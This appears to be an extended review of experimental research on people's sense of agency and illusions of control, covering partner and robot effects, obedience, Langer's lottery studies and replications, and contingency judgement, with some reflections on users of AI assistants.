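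A misleading control can also change what people do. Hsu and colleagues cite research in which people shared more information when they had more detailed control over who received it. That is risky if the control doesn't work as they think. One Facebook setting appeared to restrict data to friends but still let the apps those friends used access it, which led to a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement. If users blame themselves when a setting fails, as some did in Vaccaro and colleagues' study, the company may get few complaints.

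Hsu and colleagues think placebo settings on social media are rarely ethical, but they allow for exceptions, such as when a platform might ignore a request for more dieting videos from someone with an eating disorder. To detect misleading settings, they suggest that auditors ask users why they use a setting or how they think it works, and compare the answers with what the setting does.

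## How do other agents, orders and instructions change the feeling of control?

The machines discussed so far changed people's feeling of control by doing part of the work. A partner who does nothing can also lower that feeling, as long as the partner could have acted. Orders and instructions lower it too, even though the person following them makes every movement herself.

### A partner who could have stepped in

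In *Beyond self-serving bias* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2017), participants pressed a button to stop a ball before it rolled off the end of a slope. They sometimes played alone and sometimes believed that a person in the next room could also stop the ball. When participants stopped the ball themselves, they felt less control over the result if they believed the other player could have stopped it, even though it was always obvious who had acted. Their brains also responded less strongly to the result, which suggests they paid less attention to it.

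In a follow-up study, *Losing Control in Social Situations* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2018), participants could stop a balloon as it inflated towards a pin. They lost 1 to 30 points for stopping it, usually fewer the longer they waited, and 80 to 99 points if it burst. They lost nothing if a partner stopped it. After each trial, they rated from 1 to 8 how much control they had felt over the number of points they lost. They again gave lower ratings when a partner could have acted, although they lost fewer points on average with a partner (26) than alone (40).

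Two findings count against the idea that people give lower ratings because they want someone to share the blame. If they did, the partner should have lowered ratings most after heavy losses, but the drop was about the same whatever the loss. In *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, people took more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones, but this bias was no stronger when they decided with others than when they decided alone.

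Beyer and colleagues suggest instead that people with a partner have to think about what the partner will do, which makes it harder to choose when to act, and that this difficulty makes them feel less in control of the result. The brain scans only partly supported this idea. A region associated with thinking about other minds was more active when there was a partner, and also when people rated their control as low, but a formal test found no sign that this activity explained the partner's effect on the ratings.

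### A robot and a broken pump

A robot partner can also reduce people's feeling of control. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) had 30 people play the balloon game opposite Cozmo, a small toy robot that could stop the balloon by tapping a cube. When participants stopped the balloon themselves, they rated their control at 6.50 out of 8 if they were playing alone and 6.23 if Cozmo could have acted.

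Another 30 people played with two air pumps and no robot. The new pump always inflated the balloon until it burst, unless the player stopped it. The old pump sometimes broke down first, which saved the player from losing any points, just as Cozmo's tap did. Average ratings did not differ significantly between the new pump (5.82) and the old one (5.72). In a third experiment, a human partner and Cozmo lowered ratings by similar amounts. Ciardo and colleagues conclude that people feel less in control only if they see the other party as acting intentionally.

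The difference between the robot and the pump is less certain than this conclusion implies. The researchers did not test whether the 0.27-point drop with the robot was larger than the 0.10-point drop with the pump, and a rough calculation from their figures suggests that the difference was not significant. Participants' ratings also had no clear relation to how lifelike or intelligent they thought Cozmo was.

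Participants had less actual influence on their scores when Cozmo joined the game. A player who let the balloon burst lost about 90 points, and one who stopped it lost about 10, so a player on her own saved about 80 points by acting. But Cozmo would stop the balloon on 60 per cent of trials if she waited. She therefore lost an average of only 0.4 × 90 = 36 points by waiting, and saved about 26 by acting, so a lower rating was not necessarily a mistake.

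The old pump also stopped on 60 per cent of trials, so it reduced participants' influence by almost exactly as much as the robot did. If participants had been judging what would have happened without them, their ratings should have dropped as far with the pump as with the robot, and by much more than a fraction of a point. They may have been judging something narrower, such as how well they had timed their own tap.

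### An artificial partner called Bobby

Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, tested whether a partner needs a body to have this effect. They used a simple program, shown as a smiling emoji named Bobby, which they introduced to participants as a virtual artificial partner.

Participants pressed the space bar to stop a growing circle before it turned red. As in the balloon game, they lost fewer points the later they stopped it, and they lost the most if nobody stopped it. A tone sounded when they pressed the key, and the circle turned green 600, 800 or 1,000 milliseconds later. They then reproduced this delay with the space bar and rated their control over the outcome on a slider from 1 to 100.

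Each participant did the task alone, with Bobby able to stop the circle, and as a spectator while the circle stopped without them. When Bobby was playing, the program was set to stop the circle on 30 per cent of trials unless the participant stopped it first. The first experiment's analysis covered 123 people and included all the spectator trials, but only those trials from the other two conditions in which participants stopped the circle themselves. A second experiment, with 102 people and slightly longer delays, added a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act.

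| Experiment and condition | Average control rating | Reproduced delay as a share of the real one |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Participant only watched | 32 | 110% |
| 1. Participant acted alone | 69 | 98% |
| 1. Participant acted, Bobby could have | 63 | 91% |
| 2. Participant acted alone | 72 | 89% |
| 2. Participant acted, Bobby observed | 70 | 87% |
| 2. Participant acted, Bobby could have | 62 | 84% |

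In both experiments, participants felt less in control when Bobby could have acted than when they were alone. Their ratings did not change significantly when Bobby only watched. The effect did not require the partner to have a body, although Ciardo and colleagues had thought a body might be important.

Binding changed in the opposite direction from the ratings. Participants reproduced shorter delays when Bobby could have acted, which would indicate a stronger sense of agency if binding measures it. The evidence for this change is weaker than for the drop in ratings. In the first experiment, the statistical analysis favoured a real difference over no difference by only about 2 to 1, and adding the second experiment raised this to 3 to 1. For the ratings, the combined evidence exceeded 1,000 to 1. In the second experiment, binding also did not differ significantly whether Bobby observed or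 could act, so it is unclear whether his ability to act caused the change.

Le and colleagues think the two measures reflect different processes. On their account, people who rate their control consciously divide responsibility, and they keep less for themselves if someone else could have acted. Binding depends on how strongly the mind unconsciously links an action to its effect. A partner might strengthen this link because people have to keep track of which actions are theirs. Having a partner also gives them a real choice, since they can leave the circle to Bobby, and some earlier experiments found more binding when people had more options.

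This account is plausible, but Le and colleagues had made no prediction about binding and came up with the explanation after seeing the result. They could test it by giving people who play alone a real choice about whether to act. There are also simpler possibilities. When Bobby played, the pitch of the tone showed who had stopped the circle, so participants may have listened more closely, which could have affected their sense of time. Bobby also stopped only large circles, which left fewer late stops by participants in the analysis. Participants lost more points when they stopped early, and people in the balloon games felt less in control when they lost more. Le and colleagues did not adjust the ratings for points lost.

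### Why did spectators rate their control at 32?

The people who only watched could not affect the circle, yet their ratings averaged 32 out of 100. Le and colleagues do not explain this. They describe the condition once as a circle that stopped by itself and once as a partner doing the task, but participants had no influence in either case.

The standard deviation was also 32, so people's ratings must have varied widely. Many people probably put the slider near the bottom while others put it above the middle. If so, few felt a modest degree of control close to the average.

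Those who gave high ratings may have felt some control because things went well. The circle always stopped in time and turned green, with the same tone that participants heard when they stopped it themselves. Success also raised ratings in Oishi and colleagues' experiment, though people there were at least steering a dot. Other spectators may have rated how predictable the circle was, or how well somebody or something was controlling it. Most people had also played at least one block of trials before watching, and may have kept using the slider the same way. An average rating well above zero therefore does not show that people had any influence, which is a problem for anyone who surveys AI users about their control.

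### Taking orders and giving them

*Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* notes that psychologists have known since Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments that people who follow orders to harm others tend to feel less responsible for what they do. In 2016, Emilie Caspar and colleagues tested whether orders also change the experience of acting itself. They found weaker binding when people acted on an experimenter's orders than when they chose freely.

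*Only giving orders?* (Caspar et al., 2018) found the same result when the orders came from another participant, who freely chose what to order. Some of the actions gave someone an electric shock. The participants later swapped roles, so the person giving orders had no lasting authority. Binding was also slightly weaker when the action produced a shock.

People who give orders may also lose some of the feeling of control. Pagliari and colleagues report that commanders in the 2018 study had a weaker sense of agency than when they acted on their own. If so, neither person fully feels that they caused the harm, because the person who carried it out didn't choose it and the commander who chose it didn't carry it out. But commanders don't make the movement, and experiments by Kong and colleagues suggest that a missing movement can weaken binding by itself. Time judgements are therefore poor evidence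 about how commanders feel. Pagliari and colleagues also infer that giving an order inevitably makes people feel less responsible. That does not follow, because a commander might feel that she had little control over how someone carried out her order but full responsibility for having given it.

### Instructions from a chatbot

In a master's thesis at McMaster University, *Social influences on the sense of agency*, Edwards (2025) compared instructions from a person with those from a machine. Participants pressed a left or right key and heard a tone 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds later. They either chose the key themselves or followed instructions from the experimenter beside them or an animated figure called Cogito. The on-screen instructions described Cogito as an AI chatbot, but it only played recorded commands.

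In one study, 40 students estimated the delay at an average of 434 milliseconds when they chose freely, 457 when the experimenter instructed them and 466 when Cogito did. Only the difference between free choice and Cogito was significant. In the other study, another 40 students rated from 1 to 9 how much they felt they had caused the tone. Both kinds of instruction lowered these ratings significantly, from about 6.3 to about 5.5 with the experimenter and about 5.4 with Cogito.

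People's sense of agency did not differ significantly between instructions from the experimenter and instructions from the chatbot, Cogito, in either of Edwards's studies. Edwards still concludes that people feel less agency when a chatbot instructs them than when a person does, based on a test for a steady trend across the three conditions. With three equally spaced conditions, such a test compares only the first with the last, so it repeated the comparison between free choice and Cogito and produced practically the same statistics. An earlier experiment by Barlas, which Edwards describes, also found that instructions from people and from robots reduced agency about equally.

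It is also unclear which part of being instructed lowered the ratings, because students who chose freely decided both when to press and which key to press, while the others had to wait for a command. Instructions made students feel that they had caused the tone less, although their influence over it was the same in every condition, since the tone sounded only if they pressed a key.

### How similar is this to delegating to AI?

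Of these situations, giving orders is the most like delegation, because one party decides what should happen and another carries it out. But Caspar's commanders ordered a specific action from a person, who could also feel responsible for it. Someone who asks an AI agent to book a trip leaves many of the decisions to the agent, and no other person shares the responsibility in the same way. The orders in the experiment could also hurt someone, and harm may affect the sense of agency in a way that booking a flight does not.

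Playing alongside Bobby is more like working with an AI assistant that can take over at any moment. The results suggest that a writer may feel less in control of a paragraph she wrote herself if the assistant could have written it for her. They do not show how she would feel about a paragraph the assistant did write, because Le and colleagues excluded the nearest equivalent, the trials in which Bobby stopped the circle, from their analysis.

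When the students followed Cogito, the machine gave the instructions and they carried them out. This resembles taking an AI system's advice more than delegating to it. But people who take advice usually want a particular result and can ignore a suggestion they dislike. The students had no reason to prefer either key.

### Feeling agency over someone else's action

Working with a partner does not always weaken the sense of agency. People who act together can develop a sense of acting as a unit, which researchers call "we" agency. *Social Agency as a continuum* gives the example of two people who enter a room by different doors, flick different switches at the same moment and wonder which of them turned on the light. People can also have vicarious agency, a sense of agency over an action that they only watch someone else perform.

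Evidence that people feel vicarious agency with machines is mixed, and much of it comes from measures of binding. According to Ciardo and colleagues, Sahaï and colleagues found signs of vicarious agency when participants worked with another person but not when they worked with a desktop computer. One explanation is that people understand an action partly by simulating it with their own motor system, which they cannot do for a computer's operations. However, *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency* (Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues, 2022) reports binding for the actions of the humanoid robot iCub, especially among people who tended to attribute intentions to robots. A human shape may not be necessary, since *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors* (2025) reports the effect with a simple robot, provided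 that people saw it as a social partner and not as an object.

These results may show only that participants who watched iCub linked its action to the effect, not that they felt they were acting through the robot. In Suzuki's virtual-reality experiments, watching a recorded hand produced as much binding as acting did, but a weaker feeling of agency.

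## Do people believe they can control chance?

In most of the experiments described so far, participants had some influence over the outcome, so it was hard to say how much control they should have felt. This is clearer in a fair lottery, where nothing a player does can improve her odds. In her 1975 paper *The illusion of control*, Ellen Langer used lotteries and other games of chance to argue that people treat chance as if it were partly skill. Later researchers have replicated some of her findings but cast serious doubt on the most famous one.

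### Tickets with football players on them

*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021), a review of Langer's influence, describes her lottery experiment with 53 office workers. Each worker paid $1 for a ticket with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven picked their own ticket, and the experimenter gave each of the other 26 a ticket that matched one somebody had picked. Just before the draw, the experimenter asked the workers how much they would sell their tickets for. Those who had picked their ticket wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96.

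The winner would take the whole $53, so a ticket was worth $1 on average. If the workers priced their tickets purely by what they expected to win, the choosers were acting as though they had a 16 per cent chance of winning, and the others as though they had about a 4 per cent chance. The true chance was just under 2 per cent. With groups this small, though, a few very high prices could account for much of the difference between the groups.

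Langer proposed that people confuse chance with skill when a game of chance looks like a game of skill. In a game of skill, it makes sense to feel more confident if you choose your own equipment, know the game well, put effort into it or face a weak opponent. Langer thought that the same four cues (choice, familiarity, involvement and competition) raise people's confidence even when the cues cannot affect the odds. To test the effect of competition, she had people cut cards against an opponent who seemed either confident or nervous, although the opponent's manner could not affect the cards.

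She tested involvement with another lottery, in which people learned the three numbers on their ticket either over successive days or all at once. On the day of the draw, they could swap their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64 per cent kept the original ticket, compared with 32 per cent of the others. Those who had learned gradually were also more confident that their ticket would win. This is better evidence of a mistaken belief than the selling prices, because people said what they expected and also gave up better odds.

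### A large average and some stubborn failures

Stefan and David combined earlier experiments in a meta-analysis, *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (2013). The average effect was 0.62 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.75, which is moderate to large. But the experiments measured such different things that the results might not all concern the same phenomenon. An average of this kind also leaves out any unpublished experiments that found no effect.

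In 1995 Kühberger and colleagues had already reported four failed attempts to reproduce the ticket experiment's difference between people who chose a ticket and people who received one. They suggested that the published successes might be exceptions among many unpublished failures, though there could be unpublished successes too. Clark and Wohl add that Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec struggled to reproduce Langer's effects on confidence and betting with coins and dice. However, *The deployment of personal luck* (2002) reports that people who had a choice in a game of chance felt luckier and thought they were more likely to win.

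### Seventeen experiments on choice

In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) concluded from 17 experiments with 10,825 people that choosing does not create an illusion of control. They had expected the effect to be robust when they started their research.

They also saw other ways to explain the prices people asked for their tickets in Langer's study. Someone who picks the card of her favourite player may like it more. Langer gave both groups the same range of cards, but only the choosers could make sure they got one they liked. A chooser might also expect to feel worse if she sold her ticket and it then won. She could ask for more money for either reason without thinking that her ticket was more likely to win than any other.

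Even when people think the ticket they chose is more likely to win, choosing it may not be the reason, because some of them may have already believed that one ticket was luckier. Suppose 100 people each get one of three equally good tickets. Ninety of them know that every ticket has a one-in-three chance, but ten believe that the middle ticket has a 50 per cent chance and the others 25 per cent each. If everyone chooses, those ten take the middle ticket, and people rate their own ticket's chance at 35 per cent on average. If the experimenter hands out tickets at random, the ten get the middle ticket only a third of the time, and the average is 33.3 per cent. The average is higher among the choosers even though choosing didn't change what anyone believed about the tickets.

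In the first seven experiments, people either picked their lottery numbers (or colours on a roulette wheel) or got them at random. Those who picked did not feel more likely to win, and they did not bet more. In one lottery, both groups staked an average of 21 cents out of a 50-cent bonus. The results were the same whether people chose before or after the computer had drawn the winning number, and whether or not they knew the exact odds. Two more experiments used identical-looking chocolates that people thought might have different flavours. People who picked their own chocolate did not expect to enjoy it more, and they did not enjoy it more when they ate it. Of the participants who could decide whether to pick for themselves, 69 per cent left it to chance.

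These results could mean that the measures were too crude, so Klusowski and colleagues tested whether the same measures would detect an effect when choice was useful. In one experiment, either all six numbers had a 35 per cent chance of winning, or the chances ranged from 10 per cent for the number 1 to 60 per cent for the number 6. Choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents when the chances were equal, but choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers 20 when the chances differed. Picking the best number improved a player's chance by 25 percentage points over a random number, yet choosers bet only 5 cents more than non-choosers. An imaginary advantage of two or three points would therefore hardly have shown up in the bets.

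Asking people directly for a probability is more sensitive, and it showed a small difference between people who chose and people who didn't. In four experiments, a $1 bonus was in one of two, three or four identical boxes. With three boxes, people who chose their box gave it a 35.6 per cent chance of winning, and those who didn't choose gave theirs 32.1 per cent. When Klusowski and colleagues repeated this and stressed that the computer would pick the winning box at random, the figures were 35.7 and 33.7 per cent. Most people had no illusion of control. In each experiment, between 76 and 85 per cent gave their box its exact chance of winning.

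The last two experiments tested where the small difference came from. People estimated the chances of all three boxes before they had one, after choosing one, or after receiving one at random. Klusowski and colleagues then compared the estimates for the box each person rated highest. These were no higher after a choice, as they should have been if choosing creates an illusion. In the first of these experiments they averaged 39.9 per cent before anyone had a box, 38.4 per cent after a choice and 39.7 per cent after a random assignment, and the second gave a similar pattern. So a minority already favoured one of the boxes and took it if they had a choice.

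Clark and Wohl accept that the act of choosing changes very little, but they wonder whether Klusowski and colleagues were attacking a straw man. Lottery players choose their children's birthdays because those numbers already seem special to them. In Clark and Wohl's view, choosing can strengthen people's half-magical sense that the result is not purely random, as can many other things. The birthday example, however, supports the account in which the belief comes before the choice. The last two experiments also tested for a strengthened belief and found none, at least in a lottery that takes a few minutes and pays a dollar, whereas Langer's office workers had days to grow attached to their tickets.

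### Lucky boxes and horoscopes

Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, repeated the final three-box experiment with 3,064 Americans. The instructions said that the chances were equal, and the researchers counted how many people still gave uneven estimates, with at least one box outside the range of 33 to 34 per cent.

| Share of people with uneven estimates | Before getting a box | After choosing a box | After receiving a random box |
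|---|---|---|---|
| Klusowski and colleagues, final experiment | 24% | 19% | 36% |
| Monson and colleagues | 20.7% | 22.0% | 22.2% |

In the smaller experiment, people who received a random box were oddly prone to uneven estimates, but the larger experiment did not repeat this result. Monson and colleagues calculated that their data were 50 times as likely if choosing a box rather than receiving one made no difference as they were if it did. This is positive evidence against an effect of any notable size, which is stronger than a failure to find one.

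Monson and colleagues also examined who gave the uneven estimates. They measured passive superstition, the belief that fate, the stars or similar forces decide events whatever one does. Participants rated their agreement with eleven statements such as "Horoscopes are right too often for it to be a coincidence". Each extra point on this scale was associated with about 9 per cent higher odds of uneven estimates. Having gambled in the past year made no difference by itself, but people with more signs of problem gambling were much more likely to give uneven estimates. *Superstition predicts perception of illusory control*, by Griffiths, Shehabi and colleagues, reports a similar link in a task where people judged whether pressing a button turned on a light.

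Careless answers may explain some of the link between superstition and uneven estimates, since people who click at random will give uneven estimates and probably also agree with more superstitions than most people. Monson and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding anyone who failed simple questions about the task. They cannot tell whether superstition causes the uneven estimates, because they only measured superstition and did not vary it.

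If a woman who thinks fate favours the middle box can choose a box, she will believe that her choice has improved her chances. This is an illusion of control in the sense that she overestimates her influence, even though she does not claim any power over fate. Klusowski and colleagues showed that choosing does not produce this error, although people who already make it still do.

### Winning early

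Another of Langer's results has replicated better. In a second 1975 paper, she and Roth had people guess 30 coin tosses and rigged the results so that everyone guessed right 15 times. People whose correct guesses came mostly at the start later rated their ability to predict the tosses higher than people whose correct guesses came mostly at the end or were evenly spread.

Eben, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, repeated this experiment online with 289 people. Those with early wins remembered about 1.5 more correct guesses than those with late wins, and expected to get nearly 6 more right in the next 100 tosses. The groups differed on the same three of five questions as in the original experiment, but the differences were smaller, and only the difference in remembered guesses was significant after correcting for testing several questions.

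In the second part of the same work, Eben and colleagues found the effect again in two experiments with about 600 people each. But after another 24 tosses, with wins and losses in random order, people who had started well no longer rated themselves higher than the rest. Even straight after the first 30 tosses, people in every group rated their ability close to chance or slightly below it, so early wins had made them less pessimistic without making them overconfident. They were also rating their ability to predict the coin, not to control it. *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency* reports the opposite pattern for ratings of control over a task, which were highest when success became more frequent over time.

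### A rule of thumb for control

Thompson and colleagues (1998), in *Illusions of control, underestimations, and accuracy*, proposed that people estimate their control with a simple rule, which they called the control heuristic. Under this rule, people consider whether they intended the outcome and whether they see a connection between it and what they did. A player who wants a six, throws the dice and gets a six meets both conditions, because she intended the outcome and it happened right after she threw.

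The rule works well in daily life, since people who control an outcome usually intended it and can see how their action led to it. It fails when the intended outcome happens by coincidence. This explains why illusions of control are more common when people know beforehand which outcome they want and when the situation draws attention to success. A dice player can intend a six only if she decides on it before she throws, and she will see more of a connection between her action and the result if she remembers mainly the throws that succeeded. Thompson and colleagues list other influences, including mood, how much the person needs the outcome, and reminders of reality.

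The same heuristic can make people underestimate their control. Someone who gets vaccinated and stays healthy sees no event to connect with the injection, even if it prevented an illness. The heuristic therefore covers more than Langer's theory, which explains only why people feel too confident.

The rule's weakness is that "connection" can mean several things. Someone who picks a lottery number intends to win and knows that the result depends on that number, so the rule seems to predict that choosers will feel more in control. A defender could reply that there is no outcome to connect with the choice until after the draw. Klusowski and colleagues do not settle this, because they mainly measured how likely people thought they were to win, how much they bet and how satisfied they expected to be, and people may claim some control without expecting to do any better. Students in Cramer and colleagues'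 experiment claimed some control when they chose among identical letters.

### Why experiments without control find only one error

In Langer's games, players had no way to improve their odds. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, argue that studying situations like these led psychologists to think people generally overestimate their control. People who have no control cannot underestimate it, so any error in their ratings is an overestimate.

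Suppose everyone misjudges their control by 20 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100, half of them upwards and half downwards. If they actually have 50 per cent control, the errors cancel out and the average rating is 50. If they have no control, half answer 20 and the rest, who would have gone lower, answer 0. The average is 10, which looks like an illusion of control even though people are equally likely to err in either direction. At 85 per cent control, half answer 65 and half answer 100, the top of the scale, so the average is 82.5, which is too low.

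Collins, in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes an experiment by Gino and colleagues in which people clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. People overestimated their control when the click worked 0 or 15 per cent of the time, underestimated it at 85 per cent, and were accurate at 100 per cent. The simple example above would not predict that last result, but people have little reason to doubt their control when every click works.

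People have questioned the data in some of Gino's other papers. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her co-authors document the origin of their joint data, Moore states that Gino handled all the files for this paper. He also reports that a direct, preregistered replication of the second of its three studies largely reproduced the original results.

The argument also applies to ratings of control over machines. Le and colleagues' spectators gave an average rating well above zero, perhaps partly because they had no control and could err only by rating it too high. Similarly, people who have nearly full control over a machine will tend to report less than they have, so ratings will understate the difference between a system that leaves people in charge and one that does not.

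### How much of Langer's claim holds up

Langer claimed that people think a ticket is more likely to win if they chose it themselves. This is probably false, at least for small, brief lotteries. Her claims about competition, familiarity and involvement are still open, because Klusowski and Monson tested only choice. Early wins raise people's opinion of their ability to guess, but only slightly and briefly. People also don't seem to overestimate their control in general, since they often underestimate it when they have a lot.

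There is good evidence from gamblers for the broader idea that some people hold false beliefs about how chance works and act on them. After Ladouceur's team failed to get clear results from bets and confidence ratings, they asked experienced gamblers to say whatever came to mind while playing roulette or a real slot machine. The team classed most of the thoughts about the game as irrational or erroneous. Clark and Wohl report that questionnaire measures of belief in illusory control are also consistently linked to problem gambling. Some overconfidence among gamblers is different, such as that of a poker player who overrates her skill but does have some influence over whether she wins.

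A false belief in control can also help people. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. Patients who had a dial that supposedly lowered the carbon dioxide had fewer panic symptoms, although the dial did nothing. Like users of placebo settings in software, they had been misled about a device, so their belief was reasonable.

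Some slot machines have a button that stops the reels, but the machine determines whether the player has won when the reels start to spin. Many gamblers who press the button and win still describe a strong sense that they caused the win.

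## How do people judge whether their actions make a difference?

People who work with machines usually act many times and see a result each time, so unlike a lottery player who chooses once, they could learn from experience how much their actions matter. This requires comparing what happens when they act with what happens when they don't. People make this comparison badly when the result they want is common, and they often act so regularly that they rarely see what happens when they don't.

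### The routes she left alone

Suppose a dispatcher works with software that plans delivery routes. She can adjust a route before the driver sets off, or leave it as it is. Over 100 routes, she gets these results:

| | Driver on time | Driver late |
|---|---|---|
| **She adjusted the route** | a = 64 | b = 16 |
| **She left it alone** | c = 16 | d = 4 |

The contingency, written ΔP, is the probability of success when she acts minus the probability of success when she doesn't:

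ΔP = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d) = 64/80 − 16/20 = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0

Drivers were on time just as often when she didn't adjust their routes. She saw 64 routes go well after she adjusted them, which looks like a good record, but the 16 that went well without her adjustments are evidence that the adjustments didn't help.

Now suppose the software is much worse, and only 20 per cent of drivers arrive on time. She again adjusts 80 routes, 16 of which are on time, and leaves 20 alone, 4 of which are on time. ΔP is still 0 (16/80 − 4/20). Her adjustments now coincide with success 16 times instead of 64, so if she judges by coincidences, she will think she contributes much more when the software is good.

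Psychologists use "outcome density" to mean the overall rate of success and "action density" to mean the share of occasions on which the person acts. In the example, the outcome density fell from 80 to 20 per cent while the action density stayed at 80. A person who sees a causal link between two statistically unrelated events has a causal illusion. This is also called an illusion of control if one of the events is the person's own action.

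ΔP matches the dispatcher's actual influence only if the routes she adjusted were otherwise similar to the ones she left alone. A good dispatcher would adjust the routes that looked risky. If only 60 per cent of those would have been on time without her, she raised their on-time rate from 60 to 80 per cent, even though ΔP is 0. Experimenters avoid this problem by programming the outcomes in advance.

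### Sixty presses of a button

In the 1960s, Jenkins and Ward (1965), in *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes*, had telephone company employees press one of two buttons on each of 60 trials. After each press, a panel lit up with "score" or "no score". Participants tried to score as often as possible, and then rated from 0 to 100 how much control their choice of button had given them. The instructions explained that control meant being able to produce either light at will, and that the right answer might be zero. Ten people worked through these five problems:

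| Chance of scoring with each button | ΔP | Median control rating |
|---|---|---|
| 13% and 13% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 20 |
| 80% and 80% | 0 | 72.5 |
| 80% and 50% | 0.3 | 55 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.6 | 55 |

Participants gave the highest rating to a problem in which it made no difference which button they pressed. This group had only ten people, but others who just watched the same lights on a second panel gave similar answers, with a median of 80 for that problem.

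Another group tried to produce a circle or a square, and signalled before each press which one they wanted. In one problem, the same symbol appeared on 87 per cent of trials whatever they pressed. They tended to ask for that symbol, so they got what they wanted on 39 of the 60 trials, and their median control rating was 55. They had learned to predict the outcome and apparently mistook this for controlling it. Across the experiment, ratings correlated at 0.70 with the number of successes. Once Jenkins and Ward allowed for successes, ratings had no significant relation to contingency.

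Because participants might have understood "control" as getting what they wanted, Jenkins and Ward ran a second experiment in which they also asked how often people could produce one light if they tried, and how often they could produce the other if they switched. The answers were erratic and didn't follow the actual contingency either. In a third experiment, students first did two practice problems and learned the correct rating for each. If the practice included a problem with many successes but no control, students relied less on successes afterwards, but their ratings were no more accurate.

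Jenkins and Ward concluded that a typical participant had no abstract grasp of statistical contingency, which is probably too strong. According to *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, people in later experiments could generally tell positive contingencies from negative ones and strong ones from weak ones, but consistently made errors when the contingency was zero. Jenkins and Ward's task may have been unusually hard because participants always pressed one button or the other, so they never saw what happened when they did nothing.

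In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson let students choose whether to press a button, then showed them whether a green light came on. According to *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory*, students whose button did nothing were more likely to overestimate their control if the light came on often, which is known as the outcome-density effect. *Causal illusions in the classroom* cites experiments that found the effect with outcomes that varied in degree, with one trial a day for 24 days, and even when the supposed cause made the outcome less likely. The effect can also influence what people do next. In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, people felt more control over a light bulb the more often it lit up, and those who felt more control kept going longer as the rewards shrank.

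Part of the illusion may come from a rating scale that starts at 0, as in the experiments that Gino and colleagues criticised. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* makes this objection to the usual method, and judgements are smaller on scales that also allow negative answers. But on the same scale, the median rating was 0 when scores were rare and 72.5 when they were common, so the scale alone does not explain the outcome-density effect.

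### Too busy to find out

How often people act separately affects whether they think their actions make a difference. In *Illusions of causality*, Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) review two decades of their own experiments. They report that people believe more strongly in a useless cause when it is present on 75 per cent of occasions than on 25 per cent. The effect is strongest when the outcome is also common, because cause and outcome then coincide most often.

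People who want an outcome tend to act at nearly every opportunity, since not acting seems to waste a chance of success. If the dispatcher adjusted all 100 routes, c and d would both be zero, and she could not calculate ΔP. Jenkins and Ward asked all 102 of their participants how much control someone has if they make the same response on every trial and always get the same outcome. Of these, 49 said the person had complete control, 15 said medium control and 8 said none. The other 30 said they were uncertain, which was correct because nobody had seen what a different response would do.

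Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2012), in *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, measured how often people act when they are free to choose. Their 49 students watched a screen flash 50 times and could press the space bar after each flash to try to bring the next one sooner. Pressing had no effect on the timing. The next flash came after one second on 38 trials, which counted as successes, and after five seconds on the other 12. On average, students pressed on 75 per cent of trials and rated their influence at 37 out of 100. Those who pressed more often gave higher ratings.

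That correlation doesn't show whether pressing more raises ratings, since people who think pressing works have a reason to press more. So Blanco and colleagues encouraged some of 198 internet volunteers to press often and told others to press on half the trials. The first group pressed on 65 per cent of trials and gave an average rating of 31, and the second pressed on 48 per cent and gave an average of 26. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that chance could easily produce this difference in ratings. Individuals who pressed more still tended to give higher ratings, but this could again be because they already thought pressing worked.

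Experiments that change people's reasons for acting give better evidence. In *Reducing the causal illusion*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) had people play doctors who could give an untested drug to 30 fictitious patients. Seventy per cent of patients recovered whether or not they received it. Some participants read that their budget was ample and others that it was tight, although both groups could afford to treat everyone. In two experiments with about 200 people each, those with the tight budget treated fewer patients and rated the drug less effective. In a third, they again treated fewer patients, but the difference in ratings was not significant.

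Side effects similarly influence how much people believe in a treatment. Matute and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants could give patients a useless drug that either always caused side effects or never did. Participants gave the drug more often when it had no side effects, and came to believe in it more. Matute and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the popularity of homeopathic pills, which people can take every two hours at little risk and therefore seldom go without.

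### Does it matter who is acting?

Yarritu and colleagues tested whether people overrate their control because it flatters them, in which case spectators should judge more accurately. In the first experiment that Matute and colleagues describe, one participant decided which fictitious patients would get a useless drug, while a partner watched the same treatments and recoveries. Both believed in the drug to a similar degree.

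The second experiment varied involvement and the frequency of treatment separately. Half the participants tried to heal as many patients as they could, knowing that a peer in the next cubicle was watching on a copy of their screen. The other half only watched. Some active participants had a large supply of the drug and treated many patients, while others had a small supply and treated few. The frequency of treatment affected people's judgements more than their involvement did.

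This result casts doubt on an older experiment in which people had a stronger illusion when the supposed cause was their own behaviour. That experiment did not report how often participants acted. People trying to get a result probably act more often, so their involvement may have strengthened the illusion only by giving them more coincidences to see.

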